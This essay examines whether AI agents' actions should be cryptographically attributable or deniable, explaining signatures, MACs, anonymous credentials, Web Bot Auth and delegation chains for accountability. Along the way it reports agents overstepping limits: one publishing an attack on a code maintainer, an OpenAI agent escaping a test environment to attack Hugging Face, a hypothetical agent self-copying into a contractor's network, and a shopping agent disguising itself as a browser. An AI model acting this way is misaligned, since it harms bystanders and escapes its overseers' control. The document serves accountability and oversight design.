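# Should AI agents' messages and actions be cryptographically attributable or deniable?

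## What signatures, shared keys and credentials can prove about an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions with some autonomy. Agents now make purchases, send emails and run code. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that when an agent causes harm, investigators need to find out which system acted and under whose authority. An agent's messages can carry several kinds of cryptographic mark. Some let anyone prove where a message came from, some convince only the recipient, and others show that the agent has permission to act while hiding the person it acts for. The choice of mark determines whether the messages are attributable, meaning that evidence ties them to a particular key, agent or person, or deniable, meaning that someone other than the supposed sender could have produced the cryptographic evidence.

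The choice is contested because the people affected by an exchange want different things from it. The recipient, or counterparty, wants to know that a message is authentic before acting on it. Someone harmed by an agent needs evidence that will persuade other people. In February 2026, the software developer Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's code contribution to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may want to avoid being identified. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) points out that an individual or small firm has a real interest in not revealing its legal identity to every platform its agent uses.

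Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) argue in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* that people communicate well when they can both identify the true context of a message and protect it from reuse outside that context. But a signature, the usual tool for identifying where a message came from, makes it harder to protect, because the proof of origin stays with the message when it is copied elsewhere.

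Suppose Ana has an agent that handles her appointments. It asks a clinic's agent about a treatment she would rather keep private, books an appointment and pays a 200-euro deposit. Ana is the principal, the clinic is the counterparty, and the operator is the company that runs her agent's software and usually holds its keys. Some weeks later, Ana and the clinic dispute the deposit, and a judge examines the records the clinic has kept. "Judge" here means anyone who must decide from the evidence who sent what.

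### Three ways to authenticate Ana's message

Suppose Ana's agent uses a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The agent first computes a hash of the booking message. A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 scheme, that anyone can compute from a message. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. The agent then uses the hash and the private key to compute the signature, which it sends with the message. The clinic recomputes the hash from the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If someone has changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday" on the way, the check fails. RFC Editor's *HTTP Message Signatures*, the internet standard for signing web requests, protects the body of a request this way but warns that a recipient who checks the signature without recomputing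 the hash will accept a substituted body.

The clinic now knows that the holder of a certain private key signed exactly this text. It can also prove this to a judge, because anyone can check the signature with only the message, the signature and the public key. *DSig* (2024), a paper on fast signatures for data centres, lists this transferability as the property that separates signatures from other ways of authenticating, including the encrypted channels that carry most web traffic. Transferability provides non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot credibly deny a message to a third party. The judge still needs some reason to believe that the key belonged to Ana's agent, because an attacker can sign with a key of their own. Even if the key did belong to the agent, a thief who has copied it can make signatures that pass every check.

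Hashes also protect records. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the clinic logs Ana's enquiry, booking and deposit this way and later changes the deposit from 200 euros to 300, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone outside the clinic who has kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

Suppose Ana's agent uses a message authentication code, or MAC, instead of a signature. The two agents first agree on a secret key. Ana's agent computes a short code from the message and the key, and the clinic's agent computes it again and compares. If the codes match, someone with the key made the message. The clinic knows that it did not, so it concludes that Ana's agent did. A judge cannot conclude this from the code, because the clinic also has the key. *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov,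 Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) makes this point about a recipient called Bob, who "could have made up the message himself". The clinic is as sure of Ana's message as it was with a signature, but it has no cryptographic proof to show anyone else.

That certainty depends on how many parties hold the key. Shakib, Hafeez and Munir (2026) stress in *HDKEM*, a paper on deniable key exchange, that everyone who has a shared key can pass as the sender, including any service that set up the key and kept a copy. If Ana's operator did this, the clinic can be sure only that either the agent or the operator wrote the message. The HTTP standard uses the word "signature" whether the key is shared or part of a key pair, so a product's claim that its agents "sign" their requests does not establish what a judge could conclude from them.

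An anonymous credential lets an agent prove a fact about its user without identifying the user. Say that Ana's health insurer has issued her a signed statement that she holds a valid policy. Without showing the clinic the statement itself, her agent can send a zero-knowledge proof that its user holds one signed by this insurer and that it covers this treatment. The proof reveals nothing else. The clinic checks it against the insurer's public key and learns that some policyholder's agent is asking, but not which one. If the agent has bound a non-interactive proof to the text of the message, the clinic can also show a judge that a holder of a valid policy authorised those words, though it still cannot name the holder.

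This suits Ana's enquiry better than her other dealings with the clinic. The clinic will probably ask for a name when she books the appointment, and a deposit from a card in Ana's name identifies her even if her agent has carefully hidden her identity elsewhere.

### Properties that come apart

In ordinary speech, people call a message "secure" or "private" without distinguishing between several properties that an agent's messages can have one without another.

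The MAC gives authentication without non-repudiation. A signature can give non-repudiation without authenticating the current sender. If an eavesdropper copies Ana's signed booking and sends it to the clinic again, the signature still proves that her agent's key signed the booking, but someone else is now sending it. The HTTP standard's remedy is to include a one-time number and an expiry time in the signed material, and the clinic has to check both. Whether non-repudiation is worth having depends on the message. Shakib and colleagues contrast a vendor, which signs a software update intending to create evidence, with a utility exchanging operating data, which has no reason to give its partner transferable proof of every session. They add that parties can use a deniable channel and sign particular messages inside it. Ana's agent could therefore sign the payment and leave the medical question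 deniable.

Deniability differs from anonymity in that the recipient still knows who sent the message. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) calls it a middle case, in which the recipient can authenticate the sender but the sender does not want the evidence to convince anyone else. Ring signatures, which Shakib and colleagues use to make key exchange deniable, can provide either property, depending on who is in the group. Anyone who checks such a signature learns that a member of a stated group signed, but not which member. If the group consists of Ana's agent and the clinic's agent, the clinic knows that Ana's agent signed because its own did not, but a judge cannot tell which of them signed, so the message is deniable. If the group consists of ten thousand policyholders, including Ana, she is anonymous because neither the clinic nor the judge can tell which policyholder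 signed, although both can be certain that one did.

Anonymity is relative to a set of possible senders, which Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013) call the anonymity set in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*. A small set gives little protection. Clark and colleagues describe a Harvard student who emailed a bomb threat through the anonymising network Tor and was the only person using Tor on the university's network at the time. This evidence was circumstantial, but the student confessed.

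Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two messages came from the same sender, and anonymity does not guarantee it. Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, corresponded by webmail for months and stayed anonymous, although every correspondent could see that the messages came from one source. Similarly, if Ana's agent keeps one unnamed key for years, the clinic does not know who Ana is but can tell that the patient who asked about the treatment in March booked in May. If the agent instead makes the March enquiry under a fresh anonymous proof and the May booking in Ana's name, the clinic knows who booked but cannot connect the booking with the enquiry, unless the wording or timing gives Ana away.

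Keeping a message secret does not authenticate its sender or make it deniable. Borisov and colleagues describe a user who encrypts and signs messages with PGP, the email encryption program. An eavesdropper who stores these messages and later obtains the recipient's private key, by burglary, spyware or subpoena, can read them and use the signatures to prove who wrote them. SecureIM, an early chat system, encrypted conversations without authenticating anyone, so a user could talk in private to an impostor. Signing does not conceal a message, so every machine along the route can read a signed web request sent without encryption.

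### From action to agent, and from agent to principal

All these techniques tie a message to a key, or to some member of a group of key holders. A person who wants a refund, an apology or damages also needs to trace the message to somebody who can be held responsible. He et al. divide this path into two links that need separate evidence: one from the action to an agent, and one from the agent to a principal. In Ana's case, a signature on the booking links the action to the agent. Evidence linking the agent to its principal has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a statement that Ana signed when she set the agent up, or from the operator's customer records.

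Email has long had the same division. Under DKIM, the sending mail server signs outgoing messages with a key that belongs to its domain. When Alice receives a message from bob@gmail.com, Clark and colleagues explain, the signature shows that Gmail's servers sent it. Alice cannot verify whether Gmail checked that the sender was entitled to use Bob's account, and the signature does not show whether a person named Bob owns the account. A clinic is in much the same position when an operator signs for all its customers' agents with one company key, because it can verify that the message came from the operator but has to trust the operator about which customer's agent sent it.

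In the attack on Shambaugh, the link from agent to principal was missing, although the account that published the post and its record of activity were public. In a later post under the same title, Shambaugh reported that the person behind the agent had come forward anonymously, and had been switching between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did. The link from action to agent was also partly inferred. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that its operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI.

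An agent's statement of which model it runs on does not show who directed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, imagines a network intrusion whose logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent" and asks whether anyone should conclude that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. The name identifies a product with many users. Inside organisations, it is often unclear who directed an agent for more ordinary reasons. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that act through an account shared by several principals, and agents that serve many people without any record of whose task each one was. It holds that mature standards for closing such gaps already exist.

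That seems right for a single firm that controls its own accounts, but it is more doubtful once agents hand work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent passes a task to another, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not the agent that began the task. The paper describes tracing who caused an outcome along such a chain as still largely an open problem.

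The link between an action and an agent can fail even when the link between the agent and its owner holds. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having their own identities. A firm with shared keys may know who owns each of its agents but not which one sent a given request. The term "agent" is also ambiguous. The paper distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated. A credential for one of these is not evidence about the others.

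Sometimes the victim has neither link. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Owns This Agent?* that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. Nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Even when both links exist, they may identify the wrong party, because the principal of record can be a straw man who lent their name to someone else.

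### Four positions

Stronger links reduce privacy. If an agent proves its identity on every call, more of its actions are traceable, but each service it uses can also link all of that agent's calls over time. There are four positions on this tradeoff. Advocates of traceable agents want signed evidence linking every consequential action to an agent, and the agent to a principal who answers for it. Advocates of deniable messages want the counterparty to be certain who sent a message, but want nobody, including the counterparty, to be able to prove it to others afterwards. Advocates of anonymous but authorised agents want agents to prove that they have the permission an action requires without naming their principals or making them linkable from one use to the next. Others would hide the principal from both counterparties and platforms, and let a third party reveal the name only when a legal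 process requires it.

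## The case for agents whose actions can be traced to someone

The argument for traceability starts from how agents differ from older software. He and colleagues observe that agents act semi-autonomously, cost little to create and cross organisational boundaries, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for what they do. If a payroll program pays everyone twice, the company that runs it is easy to find. But when Ana's agent deals with the clinic's agent, which checks her cover with the insurer's agent, three organisations each have part of the record of what happened, and some of the agents may no longer exist by the time someone complains.

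Some agents will cause losses even when nobody intends harm. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives everyday examples of an agent that goes over budget when booking a trip, buys something its user told it not to buy, or discloses confidential information during a legitimate task. Whoever bears the loss will want compensation or an order that the conduct stop. Courts normally make such orders against legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations that can owe duties and be sued. An agent is not a legal person, so the claimant has to trace its action to a person or company that is. If the claimant can't do this, they go uncompensated, and people who expect never to be found have less reason to supervise the agents they send out.

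The last premise is that only evidence prepared in advance gives claimants a reliable way to trace an agent's actions to someone. Ordinary investigation sometimes works, but it worked for Hugging Face only because OpenAI happened to be investigating the same events. A claimant can also ask a court to order a hosting company to hand over its customer records, but the company may not have kept any. Advocates of traceability want signed evidence in place before anything goes wrong, so that claimants depend less on luck.

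### Does only attribution have legal force?

He and colleagues distinguish four meanings of accountability for AI agents. Transparency means that operators or the public can watch what the agent does. Reputation means that the agent has a lasting public identity and a track record, which counterparties check before they deal with it. Prevention means using permissions and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) to stop harmful actions before they happen. Attribution means a reliable path from a harmful action to a specific legal person. They consider all four useful, but claim that only attribution carries legal force for fraud, injury and breach of contract.

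Scott Shambaugh's experience supports the argument that transparency is not enough, since the agent's activity was public and he still had nobody to hold responsible. Reputation would not have helped much either. A bad reputation might warn the next maintainer, but it doesn't help the person already harmed, and an agent that is easy to create can be restarted under a new name.

However, their claim is nearly true by definition. They ask whether each conception is enough for a legal remedy, and they define attribution as a path to someone who can be the target of a remedy. A more useful question is how often an injured person needs such a remedy.

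Insurance can pay a victim without anyone finding the wrongdoer. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate victims of untraced agents. But the bureau can afford its payments because number plates and compulsory insurance keep untraced drivers rare. A potential victim, such as a clinic, could instead buy its own cover, as shops insure against theft. It would then be paying for harm that other people cause, and the insurance would give those people no reason to stop. An insurer that covers operators also needs to know whose agents caused which losses so that it can charge careful operators less.

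If the law held operators responsible for what their agents do, much as employers are responsible for their employees' conduct at work, the clinic would need to know only which company ran Ana's agent. One company key would be enough to establish that, and the company could recover the money from Ana if its contract with her allowed it. Operator liability still relies on attribution, but it requires far less evidence about individuals. It works badly when the operator is a private person running an agent at home, because the claimant must again find an unknown individual.

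He and colleagues argue that prevention is not enough because no preventive system catches everything. That is right, but attribution has gaps too. The defendant may be abroad, have no money, or be a front for someone else. Many losses are too small to sue over. Neither Ana nor the clinic is likely to hire a lawyer over a 200-euro deposit. A rule that her agent must ask her before it spends more than 100 euros would do more good than excellent evidence afterwards. And if an agent leaks her medical history, damages will not make the information private again. Attribution helps most when a loss is large enough to take to court and money can repair it.

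Tracing every agent to a legal person may not settle who should pay. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user knows which businesses took part but not which agent made the mistake, and so cannot tell whom to ask for a refund. Such a claimant needs evidence of what each agent received and passed on, as well as the names of the companies behind the agents.

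The thesis also requires less disclosure than an argument for traceable agents might suggest. He and colleagues want the path from action to person to be "due-process-gated", so that nobody can follow it at will. They contrast this with current industry practice, in which vendors of identity software register every agent, bind it to a verified human or organisational sponsor, and treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. A court's need for a defendant is a good reason for somebody to be able to find Ana, but showing the clinic her name whenever her agent asks a question, or routinely identifying people to counterparties in general, needs a different justification. He and colleagues themselves use the thesis to defend a Chinese state system that hides the name from businesses.

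### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* considers a harder version of the problem, in which the agents themselves are difficult to tell apart. It opens with an imagined case in which a householder lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in an outside mapping service and agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of them used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents that probed the routers no longer exist, the mapping service says it only relayed data, and nobody accepts responsibility for the agent that approved the connection.

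*How to Count AIs* argues that the law needs two kinds of identity for such cases. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, as banks' know-your-customer checks tie payments to identifiable people. "Thick" identity distinguishes individual agents as lasting units with coherent goals. The article considers thin identity essential but insufficient, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, and penalising a principal who could not have prevented one harm does little to prevent the next. If an agent pursues goals, taking away resources it needs for them should deter it, whether or not it is conscious. But the penalty has to fall on the agent that misbehaved, so it must be possible to identify that agent.

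The proposed solution is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it and AI agents would run it. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owners would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could grant narrower permissions to subordinate agents. For example, it might allow one agent to sign contracts up to a certain value and another only to request quotations.

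Thin identity follows directly, since a certified action can be traced to the A-corp and then to its owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Thick identity would develop through economic pressure. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. A managing agent that gave broad permissions to agents with other goals would risk losing those resources, so it would have reason to choose and audit its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. According to the article, the surviving A-corps would eventually each behave like a single agent with consistent goals and respond to the threat of damages as companies do.

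The certificate rule suits contracts, because a clinic that refused any booking without a certificate would always have an entity to sue. It suits the article's own example less well, because an agent can break into a network without showing anyone a certificate, and investigators would still have to find out by other means whose agent it was. Owners could also put very little money into an A-corp and leave claimants with a defendant that cannot pay, unless the law required insurance or a minimum of capital. The prediction about survivors describes a long-run equilibrium, so it does little for people harmed before that equilibrium is reached. The article argues that voluntary adoption is unlikely to be enough and calls for legal mandates, so the proposal depends on legislatures creating a new kind of legal person.

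The certificate rule has the same weakness as all signing schemes, which is that people who intend to use an agent for harm are the least likely to have it sign. Signatures put pressure on them only if the services they want to use reject unsigned agents, and that is largely up to the companies that run websites.

### What website operators need to know

Recognising agents also helps websites manage traffic. A single agent sending thousands of requests a minute can slow a site down for everyone. Sites usually defend against this with a rate limit, which caps the number of requests each client may make in a given time, so they must be able to tell clients apart. Network addresses are unreliable for this because many agents in one data centre may share an address, and one agent may use many addresses. If each agent signs its requests with its own key, the site can count requests by key and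 block one agent without blocking every other customer of the same operator.

Signatures also protect against impersonation. Browsers and automated programs usually identify themselves with a line of text that any program can copy, so a scraper can claim to be a well-known search engine's crawler and receive the access that sites give to search engines. If the crawler signs its requests, the site can check the signature against a key that the real company has published. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated web traffic, works this way. The company benefits too, because it becomes harder for strangers to misbehave under its name.

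None of this requires the name of the person behind the agent. Flanagan points out that services want to identify agents for several purposes, which call for very different information, and that some may not require identification at all. To enforce a rate limit, a service only needs to know that a request came from the same key as the last one. Blocking an agent also requires new identities to be scarce, because a blocked agent that can freely make new keys will be back within seconds. Requiring registration under a verified legal name would make identities scarce, but a refundable deposit or a rationed anonymous pass might too.

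Sites also have to decide how often an agent must prove its identity. An agent might present its credential once when it connects, present it with every call to a service, or sign every message in a session. He et al. call the set of actions that leave a verified record of the agent's identity the "accountability surface". The choice affects how quickly a site can block an agent as well as how much evidence it has. If a site checks credentials on every call, an agent whose credential has been revoked fails at its next call, whereas a site that checks only at connection may keep serving the agent until the session ends.

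A site can have commercial as well as security reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement challenges some business models. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, involves both kinds of interest. Amazon alleged that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has that customer's permissions and need not announce itself.

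Amazon easily identified a defendant and could see whose accounts the agent was using. It wanted the agent to declare that it was an agent, which discloses much less than naming a principal. Even that disclosure can harm users, because a site that can recognise agents can turn them away for any reason, including to protect its advertising. Flanagan mentions people who might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a general ban on agents would exclude them.

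### What NIST and the IETF have taken up

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun with agents inside organisations. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comments between 5 February and 2 April 2026 on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Under auditing and non-repudiation, they ask how to make agents log their "actions and intent" in a way that others can verify and nobody can alter, and how to tie what an agent does back to a human's authorisation. They also ask more basic questions about what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. Until these questions are answered, two firms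 could both report that they identify all their agents and mean different things.

Booth and colleagues limit the project to uses within enterprises, where an organisation has more control over its agents and can see more of what they do. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, since a firm can change its own systems without waiting for anyone else. But the argument from remedy is weakest there. If a company's own agent harms a customer, the customer already knows whom to sue, and better records mainly help the company find out what went wrong. Victims lack a defendant when the agent that harms them is unknown and comes from outside. NIST intends to produce a practice guide, with example systems built in its laboratories from commercial products. The concept paper made even that conditional on the comments, which were to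 help decide whether a demonstration was worth building.

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer research organisation and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, for a session to form a working group called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), their request, argues that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture one aspect of what happened. When several organisations are involved, these systems offer no common way to connect a user's intent with the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions, so investigators struggle to establish who initiated an action and under what authority. The group wanted to define a shared format for audit records and a way for each service to pass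 identifying context to the next.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the entry in the request's public history gives no reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their architecture in September, and AUDIT received a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. Participants in such a session discuss whether a problem is well enough defined, and of enough interest, to justify a working group. Creating the group takes a separate decision by the IETF's leadership. The agenda allowed no presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour, the largest block, for open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers were to present the needs of individual users and of companies that let agents set up cloud services, and the overview of the architecture included an item on privacy.

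Privacy deserves that attention because such records can reveal more than a browsing history does. Flanagan, writing after the meeting, compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told their agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No participant in the booking needs all of this information. Under the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, no central observer would collect it either, because the user's software, the agent and each outside service would make their own records. But the records would share an identifier so that an auditor could reconstruct the chain, and anyone else who obtained enough of them could do the same.

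## How agents sign requests and carry delegated authority

An audit record is only useful if the identities in it are genuine, so a website first needs a way to check which agent is calling. Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for automated web traffic, provides one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The draft builds on the general standard for signed web requests and fixes enough of that standard's options that a site can check an agent even if it has never dealt with the agent's operator. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. An IETF working group accepted their text as a working draft on 1 September 2026, so details may change before it becomes a standard.

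### One request under Web Bot Auth

Suppose the company that operates Ana's agent owns the domain helper.example. It generates a key pair, keeps the private key on its servers, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on the domain, called a key directory. When the agent sends the clinic a booking, it adds three header fields, which are lines of metadata sent along with a web request:

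- **Signature-Agent** gives the address where the operator publishes its keys, in this case helper.example.
- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. It also gives the times when the signature was made and when it expires, a tag marking it as a Web Bot Auth signature, and a key ID. The key ID is a hash of the public key.
- **Signature** contains the signature itself, which the agent computes from the listed parts and the private key.

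The clinic's server reads the address in Signature-Agent. If it has no recent copy of the directory, it fetches one over an encrypted connection. It then finds the key with the matching ID, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The address is unverified until the server finds a matching key in the directory.

The server also has to look up the key under that particular address. If it kept all the keys it had seen in a single list, an attacker could publish a key at their own domain, wait for the server to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names helper.example. The server would find the key in its list and attribute the request to Ana's operator. The operator could not detect this, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

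The signature must cover the Signature-Agent field and either the site's name or the page's full address; covering anything else is optional. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, because someone who sees a signed request can replay it until the signature expires. A signature that covers only the site's name and the Signature-Agent field is valid for any request to that site. Encryption hides the headers in transit, but a proxy in front of the clinic's server can read them, and so can anyone who obtains its logs. Someone with access to the headers from Ana's booking could attach them to a cancellation, and it would pass the clinic's check.

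An agent can prevent that trick by also signing the path, which identifies the page, and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting data. A one-time number stops exact repeats of a request only if the site records every number it has accepted and all its servers check the same record. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to do this.

Operators also need to replace their keys periodically. They publish the new key beside the old one, start signing with the new one, and later remove the old one. Sites still recognise the operator because they identify it by its web address, which stays the same. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. If a thief copies the private key, the operator can delete the public key from its directory, but a site that has stored the directory will accept the thief's signatures until it fetches a new copy. In the draft's example,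 sites may keep their copy for a day.

In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, Willison (2025) sent OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to a test page and recorded its signed request. The signature covered the site's name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent field, which was set to chatgpt.com. It expired after an hour and included a one-time number. The User-Agent header, which usually identifies the browser, described ordinary Chrome on a Mac, although another header gave the operating system as Linux. Nothing in the signed fields referred to Willison, who had instructed the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does.

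### What the clinic could prove about Ana's booking

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it shows nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The clinic's dispute with Ana is over a 200-euro deposit. That figure is in the body of the request, along with her name, the treatment and the day. A Web Bot Auth signature does not cover the body unless the agent adds and signs a Content-Digest field, which contains a hash of the body. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold an entire upload in memory before sending it. Without the digest, the clinic could change 200 euros to 300 in its stored copy and the signature would still be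 valid. For the same reason, an honest clinic could not use the signature to prove that the figure had always been 200.

A signature that covers a digest of the body prevents undetected changes to the amount and the day, but it still does not authenticate Ana, because the operator may use one key for every customer. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. Even if the body contains Ana's name, the clinic must rely on the operator's claim that she was the customer.

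A judge would also need evidence that helper.example had published this key at the time. The clinic learned this through an encrypted connection, which gives no proof to anyone else, and the operator may have removed the key since. A copy of the directory kept by someone independent would help. One exists by chance for Willison's request. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide by the security company Castle, reproduces OpenAI's directory with the same key ID and an expiry date of 8 August 2025, four days after the request. Operators and sites that expect disputes would need to arrange such copies in advance.

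The protocol is designed for attribution, at least to operators. Meunier and Major prohibit MACs because shared secrets "break non-repudiation". They also leave out anonymous authentication, which a separate proposal called Anonymous Bot Authentication addresses.

### A chain of two grants

A signed request can establish which operator's key was used, but the clinic may also want evidence that Ana gave the agent permission. A delegation chain can provide this evidence through a series of signed grants, which starts with the principal and continues through each agent that receives some of the principal's authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe systems in which authority passes from a user through an operator, a main agent and perhaps several sub-agents to the service that acts. They explain that the service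 must check whether the right principal authorised the specific action, because an agent can hold a valid credential for something else.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists what a chain between organisations should achieve. Each grant may pass on the same authority or less, but never more, and the recipient should be able to verify this from the chain itself. Suppose that Ana has a private key on her phone, and that her agent uses a separate payment agent. The clinic receives three signed items:

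1. Ana's key signs a grant to her agent's key. The agent may book and pay for an appointment at any clinic in her city, for up to 250 euros, until Friday.
2. Her agent's key signs a grant to the payment agent's key. The payment agent may pay this clinic up to 200 euros, until midnight on Monday. The grant includes a hash of Ana's grant, which ties the two together.
3. The payment agent's key signs a request to pay the clinic 200 euros for the booking.

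The clinic's server checks Ana's signature on her grant and reads her agent's public key from it. It uses that key to check the grant to the payment agent, then compares the terms of the two grants. The second grant lowers the cap from 250 euros to 200, names a clinic that Ana allowed, and expires on Monday, before Ana's grant expires on Friday, so her agent has passed on no more authority than it had. The server then checks that the request was signed with the payment agent's key and that the amount is within the 200-euro cap. A thief who has copied only the two grants cannot use them, because the payment agent has to sign the request with its private key.

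The lowest cap in the chain applies. If the payment agent asks for 230 euros, the clinic refuses, even though Ana allowed her agent 250. If Ana's agent writes a cap of 300 euros into the payment agent's grant, the agent's signature is valid, but the clinic rejects the chain because 300 exceeds Ana's cap of 250.

The clinic can do all this offline, meaning without contacting Ana's operator when the request arrives. Reece gives several reasons to want this. A call to the operator takes time and fails if the operator's servers are down. It also reveals to the operator where and when Ana's agent is using its authority, and therefore that she is dealing with this particular clinic.

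The drawback is that revocation takes longer. If Ana cancels the grant at noon and the clinic last downloaded a list of cancelled grants at nine, the clinic will still accept the chain. Reece proposes that recipients set a maximum age for such lists and refuse requests when their list is older than that. A shorter limit protects Ana better but requires more frequent downloads.

Offline checking also cannot enforce a spending cap across merchants, because the clinic cannot tell what Ana's agent has spent elsewhere. If the agent issued another 200-euro grant for a different clinic, both chains would pass, and Ana would have spent 400 euros under a 250-euro cap. Enforcing a total requires either a party that sees every payment, such as Ana's card issuer, or a grant that only one merchant can accept.

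Ana might also want to approve any payment above 100 euros herself. Reece requires that a grant can carry such a condition, and that agents further down the chain can tighten it but not remove it. Ana's approval would have to specify the exact payment and work only once. Otherwise, an agent could get her approval for one deposit and use it for another.

Even with a complete chain, the clinic still needs a reason to believe that the first key belongs to Ana. Reece accepts that somebody has to establish this initially, for instance by checking her identity documents. The limits also work only if the agent has no other way to act. If Ana has given it her password for the clinic's website, it can log in as her and ignore the grants. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism yet lets an organisation check, without calling back, a chain of narrowing grants that began in another organisation,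 while also supporting revocation and audit.

### Tokens and credentials

Most existing systems delegate authority with tokens, short pieces of data that an agent presents with its requests. In OAuth 2.0, the standard commonly used to let one application access an account on another, an authorisation server asks Ana for consent and then issues her agent a token. An example token from an open-source project by Alibaba names the issuer, a particular agent ("agent-001") and the services meant to accept the token, and it expires after an hour. It also contains the agent's public key, so a service can demand proof that the sender has the matching private key.

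Ana's agent can delegate work by asking the server to exchange its token for one that a sub-agent can use. The IETF draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026) combines token exchange with proof that the agent holds its key, and adds rules for delegation and human oversight. With this approach, Ana does not have to look after a private key, and the server can keep a running total or refuse to issue more tokens after she withdraws her consent.

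However, the evidence is weaker. Reece points out that token exchange can record that one party acts for another, but an outside recipient can't use it to verify that authority narrowed at every step or that the principal stayed the same. The recipient often has to trust the issuer's policy on both points. Ana has also signed nothing, so a judge who examines the token learns only that the server recorded her consent, and has to decide whether to believe the server.

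Verifiable credentials rely less on one server, because anyone with the issuer's public key can check them. But a credential is a statement about its holder, such as the insurer's statement that Ana has a valid policy, and it does not by itself permit her agent to do anything. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, therefore adds a separate signed object called a Delegation Grant. The recipient evaluates a function:

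Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false}

Here C is the set of credentials, π is proof that the sender controls the relevant keys, Δ is the ordered chain of grants, P is the recipient's policy, and S is current information about revocation. In Ana's case, C would contain the insurer's statement and Δ would contain the two grants. The result is true only if everything is valid and the chain permits the requested action.

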